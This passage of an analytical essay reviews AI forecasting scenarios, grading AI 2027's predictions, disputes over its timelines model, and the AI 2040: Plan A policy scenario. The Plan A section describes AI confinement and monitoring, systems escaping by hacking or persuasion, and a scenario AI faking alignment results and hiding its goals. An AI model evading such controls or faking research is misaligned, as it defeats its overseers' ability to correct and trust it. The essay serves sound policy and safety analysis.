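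*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) scores the essay more systematically. It identifies 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and rates 19 as clearly right, 9 as ambiguous or nearly right, and 7 as clearly wrong. The published totals for the last two groups are 8 and 6, an addition error. The share of predictions rated clearly right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024.

Each prediction received 0 to 2 points for correctness and 1 to 5 for difficulty, from 1 for a fact already generally known to 5 for a prediction with no trend to base it on. The reported average for correctness was 1.43, though the counts in the table give 1.34. The product of the two scores averaged 3.37. Under the same system, Isaac Asimov had averaged 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for the product, but he was predicting 36 years ahead on average.

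The scoring took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so another judge could reach different results. For example, Kokotajlo had predicted that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024. The evaluator listed this among the most impressive predictions, but Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models that year.

Readers also tend to overlook that the story was heading toward an AI takeover in 2027. In a later note on the essay, Kokotajlo explained that his median date for advanced AI was about 2029 when he wrote it, but the story led him to the earlier date. He found the takeover hard to write, so he published the years before it and never finished the rest. He suspected that many people who expected nothing dramatic for twenty years had read the essay and agreed with it, without noticing that the abilities it described were most of what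 a takeoff would need.

Kokotajlo says the weight this record should carry in favour of *AI 2027* is "not zero, but not infinite". He says he reasoned from each technology to its obvious next use, from predicting text to chatbots to agents, and got "kind of lucky" with the exact years. *AI 2027* has a shorter time horizon but has to get more technological changes right. There is also a selection problem, because other people wrote stories at the workshop and readers naturally go back to the one that came true. A fair test of the method would score all the workshop stories.

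### Grading the scenario's first year

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, wanted people to check it, and in February 2026 they did so themselves. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates, for 15 numerical predictions, how fast each quantity moved compared with the story. A pace of 1 means the quantity moved exactly as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall estimate was about 0.65.

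The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy. It had AI scoring 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, up from 72 per cent. The best actual score was 74.5 per cent, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company was worth $500 billion in October 2025, while the leading company in the scenario reached that value in June. Computing power grew mostly on schedule, although it was unclear whether anyone had done a much larger training run since early 2025.

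*AI 2027* did worst at predicting how quickly AI would speed up AI research, which drives its plot. The AI Futures Project estimated that this speed-up had progressed at only about 17 per cent of the predicted pace, though it considers that grade arguably too harsh. After the scenario came out, a randomised trial found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools, so the group lowered its estimate of how much AI had helped in early 2025. By the end of the year, it thought the help had grown to about the level it had originally assumed for the start of the year.

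The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category before combining them, which gave 0.58 to 0.66. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. Their reason for the lower figure is sensible, since they were already fairly sure how much computing power companies would buy and much less sure what it would let AI do.

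The AI Futures Project found most of the descriptive predictions in AI 2027 on track. As predicted, companies advertised agents as personal assistants in 2025, and the agents struggled to find regular users. The race between companies was clearly closer than in the scenario. OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it in the story, but the project put the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. AI 2027 had also said that extreme chatbot incidents would no longer happen in ordinary use unless a user encouraged them. The project could not decide whether the episode in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler" contradicted this prediction.

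Kokotajlo and Lifland also use the pace of events to forecast. They write a detailed trajectory, measure how fast events are following it, and stretch or shrink the rest of the timeline to match. At 65 per cent of the scenario's speed, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected growth in chips and research staff to slow, so they moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July 2026 they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 per cent, and in August they gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent.

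The August revision used a different set of predictions. The group dropped some old ones, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which removed the poor result on SWE-bench. Removing outdated tests is reasonable, but part of the improvement may come from counting different predictions.

### The story's 2026 and the real one

The scenario opens 2026 with AI automating much of the coding at OpenBrain. The company's research moves 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI at the start of the year, and about 1.9 times as fast by the end. For months it was hard to tell whether anything similar was happening in reality. Researchers who tried to repeat the randomised trial found that many programmers were no longer willing to take part if they had to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small.

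Better evidence came in November, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent more than eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

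In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. This is more impressive than a multiplier of 1.7 at OpenBrain, which would cover only algorithmic progress. The group calculates that it puts Anthropic five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, the scenario's prediction of this speed-up had been its least accurate.

This result is uncertain, partly because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists further uncertainties. METR's main measurement, based on benchmark scores, shows growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from every developer included,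 the figure is only 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, in which case it has sped up less than it seems, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this report, considers it strong evidence. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already met this definition.

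One comparison, however, suggests that the scenario overestimated the length of the tasks that AI can finish alone. Researchers describe this length with a "time horizon". A model with an 80 per cent horizon of two hours succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. A central version of the scenario's forecast puts the horizon for coding at about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about real work inside their companies. The scenario's horizons were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's, and the gap at OpenAI was growing.

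Naam's comparison is partly unfair, because the scenario's forecast concerned tidy benchmark tasks and real research is messy. But in the story, OpenBrain's AI becomes good at real research and at benchmarks at the same time. Naam's and METR's findings may also both be right. An AI that can't manage a month-long project could still greatly speed up a laboratory by doing thousands of short jobs. If so, the scenario was right about the speed-up but overestimated how independently AI would have to work to produce it.

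Actual revenues have been close to those in *AI 2027*. The scenario's leading company reaches $55 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and by the middle of that year actual revenues had moved ahead of the predicted path.

In the 2025 scenario, the Chinese government merges its leading AI efforts in mid-2026 and makes computing power a national priority. This does not seem to have happened, and the group wrote in August that it would probably have heard if it had. The scenario's Chinese models are about six months behind, while one index of AI ability put the actual gap at about four. The group suspects that this index overrates the Chinese models, because a four-month gap would imply that China already had a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The group still thinks 12 per cent is a reasonable guess for China's share of the world's computing power, but it has little information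 about this.

The scenario was also too optimistic about security. In it, OpenBrain has by then protected itself against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. In August, the group doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI deserved the same security rating, because neither was secure against its own AI agents. The group thought its largest numerical error concerned public attention to AI. The survey it had chosen showed no increase in how much people cared about AI, but the group believes that interest has grown and that it picked a poor measure.

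### The dispute over the timelines model

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model behind the dates in AI 2027. One version of the model extrapolates AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, until AI can code as well as the best engineers. If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, growth is exponential. AI 2027 also gave substantial weight to a faster curve, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Titotal objected mainly to this faster curve.

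If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, even an infinite number of doublings takes only 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 50 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon in just over four years, wherever it starts. If AI needs 13 doublings to reach the goal, it arrives after about 37 months. If today's horizon were a thousand times shorter, AI would need ten more doublings and would arrive after about 46 months. If every doubling took five months, those ten would add 50 months.

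A model like this produces early dates almost regardless of what AI can do today, so its dates depend mostly on the assumption about the curve. titotal argued that the authors had given too little evidence for that assumption, and pointed out that a graph they had shared did not match the model. The authors admitted the error and later plotted both curves together. In their February grading, the real time horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a proper run of the model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the faulty graph.

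Their main defence was that the model had only loosely informed the story, which fits the order in which they wrote the two. Lifland had not fully trusted the model either. Its median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but his own was 2030, to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He now thinks 2030 looks like the better forecast. Their reply is fair as a defence of the story, but in making it they concede most of titotal's point about the model. Readers who saw a detailed research supplement next to the scenario would naturally have assumed that the dates came from it.

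The group replaced the model in December 2025, and in August 2026 it reduced its reliance on time horizons. It had come to agree that people can reasonably disagree about the shape of the curve and therefore get very different dates. It now preferred a method that starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that they were working at twice their normal speed, a gain of 1, and that this gain doubled every five months. He also guessed that AI could replace human programmers altogether when the speed reached 20 times normal, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to the spring of 2028. The inputs are still guesses, but a critic can immediately see how each one affects the date.

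### Why the most likely year can come before the median

Another complaint was that the authors had named their scenario after a year in which most of them did not expect its main event. 2027 was their most likely year, or mode, but their medians, the dates by which they gave the event a 50 per cent chance of having happened, were later.

The most likely year for AGI to arrive can be earlier than the year when its cumulative probability passes 50 per cent. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 12 per cent in 2029, with the remaining 48 per cent spread thinly over later decades or assigned to "never". The most likely year is 2027, but the forecaster sees only a 25 per cent chance of AGI by the end of that year and a 75 per cent chance that it will come later or not at all. The cumulative probability passes 50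 per cent during 2029.

The uncertainty in dates like these is lopsided because a project can run decades late but can't finish before today. Suppose a story has five steps in sequence, each with a 60 per cent chance of taking four months and a 40 per cent chance of taking a year. A writer who picks the more likely duration every time will write a story that lasts 20 months. The average is 36 months, and the chance that all five steps go quickly is about 8 per cent. A scenario built from the most likely next event will therefore tend to move too fast, even if the writer judges every step correctly.

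### Forecasts that moved away from 2027 and back

The authors have changed their dates several times since April 2025. They have also changed the milestones, which makes the forecasts harder to compare. An "automated coder" is an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" has to meet the same standard for research, which is more demanding.

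| Date of forecast | What the authors expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for AGI is 2028, and Lifland's for a superhuman coder is 2030 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029, and Lifland's is in the early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is mid-2028, and Lifland's moves by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again; Kokotajlo puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 per cent |
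| November 2026 | All of them expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

Some journalists treated the later dates given at the turn of the year as a retreat. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a correction saying it had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027, according to Longterm Wiki's summary, *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April it was moving back towards earlier dates. Another update in August changed the method more than the dates.

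The change in November was much larger, and METR's report was the biggest reason for it. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They reached their new dates in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and extending what employees report about their own productivity gives mid-2028. When they kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. All the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, though Lifland and colleagues think companies and governments urgently should.

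They wrote the update in a hurry and warn that it may contain errors. They also report a forecasting failure. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. They have some ideas about what went wrong, but no firm explanation. Either the new model missed something important within three months, or METR's estimate is too high and they have put too much weight on it. Either way, the November dates need wide margins of error.

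### Can the authors grade themselves?

Anyone who grades their own predictions has to decide what counts as a prediction, which measurement settles it and how to average the results. Each of these choices can make the predictions look more accurate. The authors have been fairly open about their choices. They explained why they preferred the less flattering average, acknowledged their worst errors and published a spreadsheet of the 2025 grades, so outsiders can redo the calculation. But Naam, who chose a different measurement, judged the same scenario much more harshly.

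*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most of its measures for 2025, but many of its critics would have done worse. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey of forecasts for 2025 with the AI Futures Project and the website AI Digest. The respondents were also too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, where they predicted 88 per cent by the end of the year and the best score was 81. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, while *AI 2027* came close on OpenAI's. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at a longer period of 18 months and found that almost everybody had expected slower progress than occurred. Skilled forecasters of world events did worst, along with the general public, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

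The scenario's accuracy on these numbers is weak evidence for its most disputed parts. Supporters of the view that AI is a normal technology also expected benchmark scores to rise, so rising scores do little to favor either side. Evidence on whether AI is producing a sustained speed-up in AI research is more informative, because *AI 2027* depends on such a speed-up and its critics expected obstacles to slow it down. METR's estimate is therefore more informative than all the revenue figures together, which makes the missing evidence in that report more frustrating.

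The grades are even less informative about what happens after the speed-up. The scenario's claims about an AI that hides its goals, a committee that splits 6–4 and a government that loses control without noticing all concern 2027 or later. A correct forecast of OpenAI's income does not make any of them more likely. In February 2026 the authors guessed that at the end of the year it would still be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027. They are now much more confident about the timing than they expected to be, mainly because of a single report about one company.

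## AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario written as a recommendation

*AI 2027* has two endings and recommends neither. Its authors spent much of the following year writing a scenario they would recommend, published on 9 July 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*. Kokotajlo, announcing it for the AI Futures Project, wrote that it describes what should happen rather than what will, though the group considers it "plausible enough to aim for". According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the authors individually give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening.

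In AI 2040: Plan A, the AI Futures Project recommends a plan to governments and predicts what would happen if they adopted it. These predictions are harder to grade than those in AI 2027. If no government adopts the plan, nobody will find out whether they were right, so readers have to judge the scenario on its reasoning.

### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

In the story, AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and in 2029 the United States and China agree to stop racing. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Under the agreement, AI companies have to make their research public, which allows dozens of firms around the world to catch up with the leaders. Companies keep training and selling AI, but only in data centres that both governments can inspect, and only up to a capability limit that the two countries raise together. In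 the mid-2030s the countries stop raising the limit at roughly the level of the best human experts and use AI systems at that level to work on alignment. Superintelligence follows in 2040.

Each side also keeps the means to destroy the other's computing capacity. "AI 2040: Plan A" calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine. In the scenario, China puts data centres in Canada, where American forces could easily reach them, and America puts some in Mongolia, next door to China.

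The economic model in *AI 2040: Plan A* has world output growing about 200-fold in the 2030s, an average of 70 per cent a year. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, describes the results in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. Expert-level AI takes over most office work, and the American government pays every citizen a dividend that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and rises with the supply of computing power.

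*AI 2040: Plan A* compares its recommendation with four other courses America could take, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. America could sabotage foreign projects to gain time (Plan B), use up its lead on safety work (Plan C), keep racing (Plan D) or shut down frontier development (Plan S). The authors have some sympathy for Plan S but think it would be unstable and hard to win support for.

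### Testing a policy by writing out its future

The group had described its method in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* in October 2025. The writer assumes that somebody adopts a policy and writes out what happens next, as in AI 2027, checking whether any government or company would benefit from evading it. Once the scenario is coherent, critics challenge it by changing an assumption. They might suppose that alignment is much harder than expected, that the head of the leading company secretly wants to be a dictator, or that AI arrives later, giving China time to build its own chip industry.

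Some proposals fail before such questions arise. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a call for "democratic, multinational" development of advanced AI. It sounds good, but its supporters may find that they cannot describe a single meeting or decision that would follow from it. Retraining programmes for people who lose their jobs to AI are easier to describe in a scenario, because office workers could move into manual work, as workers have moved between industries before. But the writer then has to say how many manual jobs there are, and how long the AI systems that replaced the office workers would take to solve robotics as well.

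The authors caught a mistake of their own this way. Their American-Chinese pause came before the technology needed to verify it, so they added an emergency programme called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", after the American programme for Covid vaccines. The discovery also changed what they wanted governments to do in the real world.

"AI 2040: Plan A" compares a scenario to a builder's blueprint, which a client can reasonably demand before awarding a contract. It also admits that readers can't tell from a story which details the plot depends on. In Plan A, for example, companies resume building stronger AI in January 2030, once they are satisfied that nobody can steal their models. That date could slip by years without harming the plan, but the plan would be in serious trouble if experts never agreed on whether theft was possible.

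One reader objected that governments often ignore their own interests, citing Donald Trump's tariffs. Kokotajlo replied in the comments on the AI Futures Project blog that he uses incentives as a sanity check. He said a plan may depend on a president behaving irrationally, as long as its author argues that the president probably will.

Plan A makes one large exception to this rule. Alexander explains that the authors chose to give America unusual foresight, while every other country pursues its own interests and tries to thwart America when that serves those interests.

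### Finding the chips

Plan A describes who would verify a slowdown and how, which politicians can leave out when they call for one. Verification requires finding the world's AI chips. Plan A starts with new chips, because only a few companies design them and only a few manufacturers, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in America and SMIC in China, can make them. The American and Chinese governments order these firms to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to the factories.

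Chips already in use are harder to track. Most sit in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and inspectors can trace many of the others through sales records. Plan A estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The owners then move them to licensed sites, where auditors from the other country check that monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it. Alexander thinks this equipment would take one to two years to develop.

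That leaves 1.5 per cent. *AI 2040: Plan A* assumes the worst case, in which China has hidden its missing chips and is using them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. Estimating how long this would take requires a rule that relates computing power to the speed of a takeoff. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) gives the scenario authors' best guess that a takeoff with a tenth of the computing power would go six times slower. Larsen is 80 per cent confident that it would go between 3.5 and 8 times slower.

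If the same rule holds for larger cuts, a project with 1.5 per cent of a leading project's computing power would move about 26 times slower, and a six-month takeoff would take about 13 years. This fits the conclusion in "AI 2040: Plan A" that a secret project would need more than a decade. But at the low end of Larsen's range, it would need only about five years, and the cheater could finish long before 2040. Larsen says members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and that their estimates remain very uncertain.

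Secret projects also affect what the legal ones may do. A better algorithm found in a legal laboratory can spread to a hidden one, but a warehouse full of chips cannot. Plan A therefore lets AI improve mainly through more computing power and restricts progress in algorithms. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that this piles up "dry tinder". If the deal collapsed, companies could turn all the extra chips to AI research, and the takeoff might be faster than if there had been no deal. Larsen suggests writing a version of Plan A that limits computing power instead, and concedes that it would be easier to enforce. A one-page proposal for a slowdown probably would not have prompted this argument.

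Friedman doubts that verification can do as much as Plan A requires. The two countries would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors, and each would suspect the other of using inspections to spy. He also cites the group's own progress report, in which the group concedes that much of the core work on inspection and monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. In the scenario, governments go from prototypes to a near-complete count of the world's AI chips in about three years.

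The timeline has tightened since July. In November the authors moved their forecasts earlier, and they now expect AI to outperform the best human researchers in 2027, two years before the scenario's fictional deal.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, objects to arms control for AI on the more basic ground that AI is a general-purpose technology for which countries compete over computing power, factories and talent, not a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. This is a fair objection to a treaty that tries to count AI systems, but it is weaker against Plan A, whose inspectors count chips and watch factories. They could do little about talent, however.

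### Why the authors chose about a decade

"AI 2040: Plan A" delays superintelligence by only ten years, despite its dangers. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread its development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The main reason for not going slower is that the deal might not last. Alexander mentions the nuclear treaties between America and Russia, which held for decades before their suspension in 2023, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two years.

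Friedman quotes the authors' estimate that the deal has about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be a little over 6 per cent annually, and a thirty-year deal would have about a one in seven chance of surviving intact. Anyone who wants a much longer delay needs some reason to think the agreement would become more stable over time.

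The estimate needs more work, and Larsen wants somebody to study more seriously how often past agreements have broken down and how closely they resemble a deal this large. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) in Sweden has analysed 128 arms control treaties dating from 1817 to 2021, and thinks the record should worry people who are optimistic about AI governance.

A longer delay would also become harder to enforce as chips and algorithms improve. A dangerous system that once needed a data centre the size of a city might then need only a university's computers, which inspectors would struggle to find. Alexander adds his own reason, which the authors left out of the main text. The longer the world waits for safe superintelligence, the longer it has to survive nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics without its help.

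### Keeping expert-level AI under control

"AI 2040: Plan A" does not assume that the AI systems of the mid-2030s are aligned, and relies mainly on confinement. The systems run in guarded data centres, where staff search people for storage devices on their way in and out. Connections to the outside are so slow that a system would need decades to send out a copy of itself. In an example with invented numbers, a ten-terabyte model would take about 25 years to leave over a link of 100 kilobits a second. A site that served millions of customers would have to send out data much faster than that, so the limit seems better suited to research sites.

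AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything the confined systems do and report anything suspicious to humans. Without a race, companies have no reason to adopt the unreadable reasoning that made Agent-3 hard to supervise in AI 2027, so people can still follow the systems' reasoning. Researchers also build some misaligned systems on purpose, under especially strict conditions, to find out whether they could escape by hacking or by persuading people. If a system escapes, the plan is to bargain with it. Alexander concedes that none of this would contain a superintelligence, which is why the companies stop at the level of human experts.

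The confined systems do most of the alignment research, so a misaligned one could fake its results, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027. Researchers must therefore first get enough honest work out of the systems to make them more trustworthy, and only then give them the harder problems. Nate Soares of MIRI calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but expects it to fail at this step. In comments that Mowshowitz collected, Soares predicts that people working with AI on alignment will probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer would be that modern methods cannot produce a safe superintelligence, and that people would be unlikely to listen. Soares prefers Plan S, but thinks attempting Plan A might produce the evidence that convinces governments to switch.

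Around 2040, when people are very confident that AI is aligned, they give it control of what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents and party leaders still make everyday policy, but AI controls the nuclear weapons. It would refuse to help with a coup or to launch the weapons without good reason. An AI that humans cannot overrule comes close to the usual meaning of loss of control. In Plan A people choose this arrangement, and whether it ends well depends on whether they were right that the AI is aligned.

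The AI systems begin building superintelligence soon after the handover, but Alexander says the authors chose this timing to keep the story moving. He says that if the systems needed until 2100 to be sure that building it was safe, people should let them wait. Richard Ngo, a researcher who advised on drafts, would like a slower handover, and Mowshowitz writes that he and the authors would too.

### Would either government sign?

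"AI 2040: Plan A" explains at length why China would agree to the deal. Its leaders would share American leaders' fears of disruption and loss of control. China would also be losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The National Institute for Public Policy also starts from China's weakness, but concludes that China gains by slowing others while it tries to speed up. If so, China might sign the deal intending to cheat, and the deal would depend on inspectors detecting violations.

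Friedman objects that a shared danger does not give two rivals a bargain they can both accept. Plan A gives China access to American research and time for its companies to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to make. If America kept its lead, Beijing would see the deal as a way of containing China. Friedman also doubts that Chinese leaders would agree to the deal once they understood superintelligence. They might understand it and still prefer weaker AI that the Communist Party alone controls.

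Mowshowitz partly agrees, since there may be no terms that both countries would sign if China insists on equality and America insists on staying ahead. But he argues that agreements often look impossible until governments make them, and that both sides would have much to gain from this one.

The engineer Kyle Corbitt does not expect Canadian voters to welcome hosting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if America has chosen Canada because the buildings there would be easy to destroy. Friedman fears that such exposed sites could make a crisis worse. A country with nuclear-armed submarines can wait out a false alarm because it can still retaliate later, but a country that expects to lose its data centres may feel that it has to strike first.

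The American half of the story is the weaker one. The president chooses a plan, compels the AI companies to obey it and commits the country to it for more than a decade. Friedman points out that private owners control the laboratories, Congress controls the money, courts would hear the companies' complaints, and a formal treaty would need the Senate's consent. Tóth Csaba, a reader of the announcement, says "AI 2040" considers many scenarios but omits one in which voters fear AI and dislike the companies, so a candidate could promise to nationalise them.

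Friedman is right that a test of a policy should not take for granted the political change that the policy needs. "AI 2040: Plan A" assumes that America will act with foresight. This can reasonably be defended, since advice to a government always supposes that the government might take it. But over eleven years "America" means several presidents and Congresses, and a group of very rich companies that the authors expect to oppose the plan. The group's own method is meant to examine the incentives of these actors.

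Ryan Greenblatt, one of the authors, agrees that Plan A is unlikely to happen but thinks a partial or badly executed version would still help, since verification and openness about research would achieve a lot on their own. Friedman would start with much less: crisis hotlines, shared tests for particular dangerous abilities, limited visits to declared civilian data centres, and concessions that either side could reverse. The two positions are closer than Friedman's tone suggests. Larsen is also looking for politically easier versions, such as one in which companies share a filtered account of their research instead of all of it.

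### The cost if superintelligence is not coming

Some critics object to any delay. The economist Maxwell Tabarrok asks what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Mythos, Anthropic's powerful 2026 model, safe. He expects alignment to keep improving along with AI, because customers want products that follow instructions. Larsen answered that the plan is to move quickly to AI as capable as top human experts, and to pause only then. His answer corrects Tabarrok's description of the plan but doesn't address his belief that companies would solve alignment anyway.

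Ramez Naam, whose measurements of AI's progress at real work counted against AI 2027, grants that Plan A aims to prevent tyranny. He still thinks its controls on computing would likely lead to authoritarianism, and says they violate at least the spirit of the American constitution's protections for speech and privacy. He would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff and a risk of losing control of AI. Mowshowitz thinks such evidence already exists and doubts that any amount of it would satisfy Naam.

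Most of these disputes depend on whether superintelligence is near. Alexander accepts that if AI brings only some impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything and none of this really matters". But a world that had adopted Plan A would have given up a good deal of privacy and commercial freedom by then. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked what the downsides would be if AI turned out to be a normal technology, and how people would adapt the plan.

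Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, is unsure which of these worlds he lives in. He suggests that the two sides agree now on a list of warning signs, perhaps unemployment above 25 per cent or a terrible pandemic, and become more open to a slowdown if enough of them occur. Sceptics could accept this because they do not expect the signs to appear. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have already disregarded several warning signs they once took seriously. A superintelligence might also arrive before unemployment rose.

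### Readers and unfinished work

Ngo thinks Plan A is hard to use because it mixes advice with prediction, so readers cannot tell which events the authors want and which they included for realism. For example, the consortium of governments in the story makes a series of sensible decisions, and a reader may wonder whether the authors expect this or only hope for it. Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the advice from the predictions, though this helps only those who read it.

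It is also unclear who the readers are. In a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter thought the material too strange to persuade anyone who deals with ordinary politics all day. Toby Tremlett, who started the thread, guessed that politicians' staff read it and that such work makes the authors more likely to be asked for advice. The authors did have policymakers in Washington in mind, and according to Alexander, they moved the auction of distant galaxies to an epilogue to avoid putting those readers off.

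Asked about the group's audience in 2025, Kokotajlo said his first priority was to be right, his second was to explain the ideas clearly to a wide public, and reaching particular powerful people was "maybe third". Alexander hopes Plan A will serve as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes to ban data centres, or to weaken safety rules to beat China, voters can ask where that leads and whether it is better than Plan A.

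The day after publication, Larsen called for detailed scenarios of several alternatives to Plan A, including a complete halt, strict domestic regulation before any international deal, and a single international laboratory that stays well ahead of everyone else. He also listed what his own team had not worked out. They are not economists and call their economic model "relatively scrappy". They know less about politics than about AI, and want experts to examine how the Chinese Communist Party would regard the deal. They would limit how persuasive AI may become, but have no precise rule for distinguishing persuasion from teaching.

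They have not settled what to do about AI weapons either. If the deal bans them, a country that builds them in secret could gain a military advantage. If it allows them, America and China may end up in another arms race, this time with weapons that Larsen thinks could destroy the planet.

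## Sets of contrasting futures from the UK government and the Centre for Future Generations

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040: Plan A* each depend on the judgement of one small team. A government planning hospitals and schools for the next decade can't base those plans on one team's story, so official planners tend to write several. The UK's Government Office for Science has done this for AI twice. For the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, it quickly wrote five scenarios for 2030, but it did not publish them until April 2025. A new set followed in June 2026. The Centre for Future Generations used similar tools in 2024 and 2025 but made different choices.

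### Cutting 32 combinations down to five

The Government Office for Science developed the first set, in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), from a list of 27 uncertainties, including whether AI will learn to improve itself, whether chips will run short and how the public will feel about AI. More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government helped with the project. The Office grouped the 27 into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

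For each of the five uncertainties, the Office described two extreme but plausible outcomes in 2030. For capability, these were systems that improve gradually and respond to requests under human supervision, and an early form of AGI that improves itself and can set its own goals. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each can combine in 32 ways, far too many for a policy team to work with. The Office conceded that the two-way split is "unrealistically binary" and later put the detail back in.

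Morphological analysis shortens the list by comparing outcomes two at a time. There are 40 possible pairs, which is a manageable number to argue about. If two outcomes cannot go together, every combination containing both of them goes. Fixing two of the five outcomes leaves the other three free, and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so the first excluded pair takes 8 of the 32 combinations with it. Later exclusions often remove fewer, because some of their combinations have already gone. An invented series of exclusions might run like this:

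| Excluded pair | Combinations removed | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| High capability with open access | 8 | 24 |
| Open access with high safety | 4 | 20 |
| High safety with low use | 4 | 16 |
| Low use with high global cooperation | 3 | 13 |

Four judgements are enough to reduce the 32 combinations to 13, the number left after the Office's own analysis. All four fit what experts said in its workshops. For example, the experts expected very capable AI to belong to big companies because it would need so much data and computing power. But the Office cannot have excluded exactly these pairs, because that would have ruled out two of its final scenarios, one combining high capability with open access and the other combining fairly safe AI with low use. It rejected combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent and kept some that were merely surprising.

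The experts then voted on the 13, and the Office used the votes to pick five that were diverse and interesting. Nobody was voting on which futures were most likely. The Office scored each of the five from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| 2023 scenario | Capability | Safety | Open access | Global cooperation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
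| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
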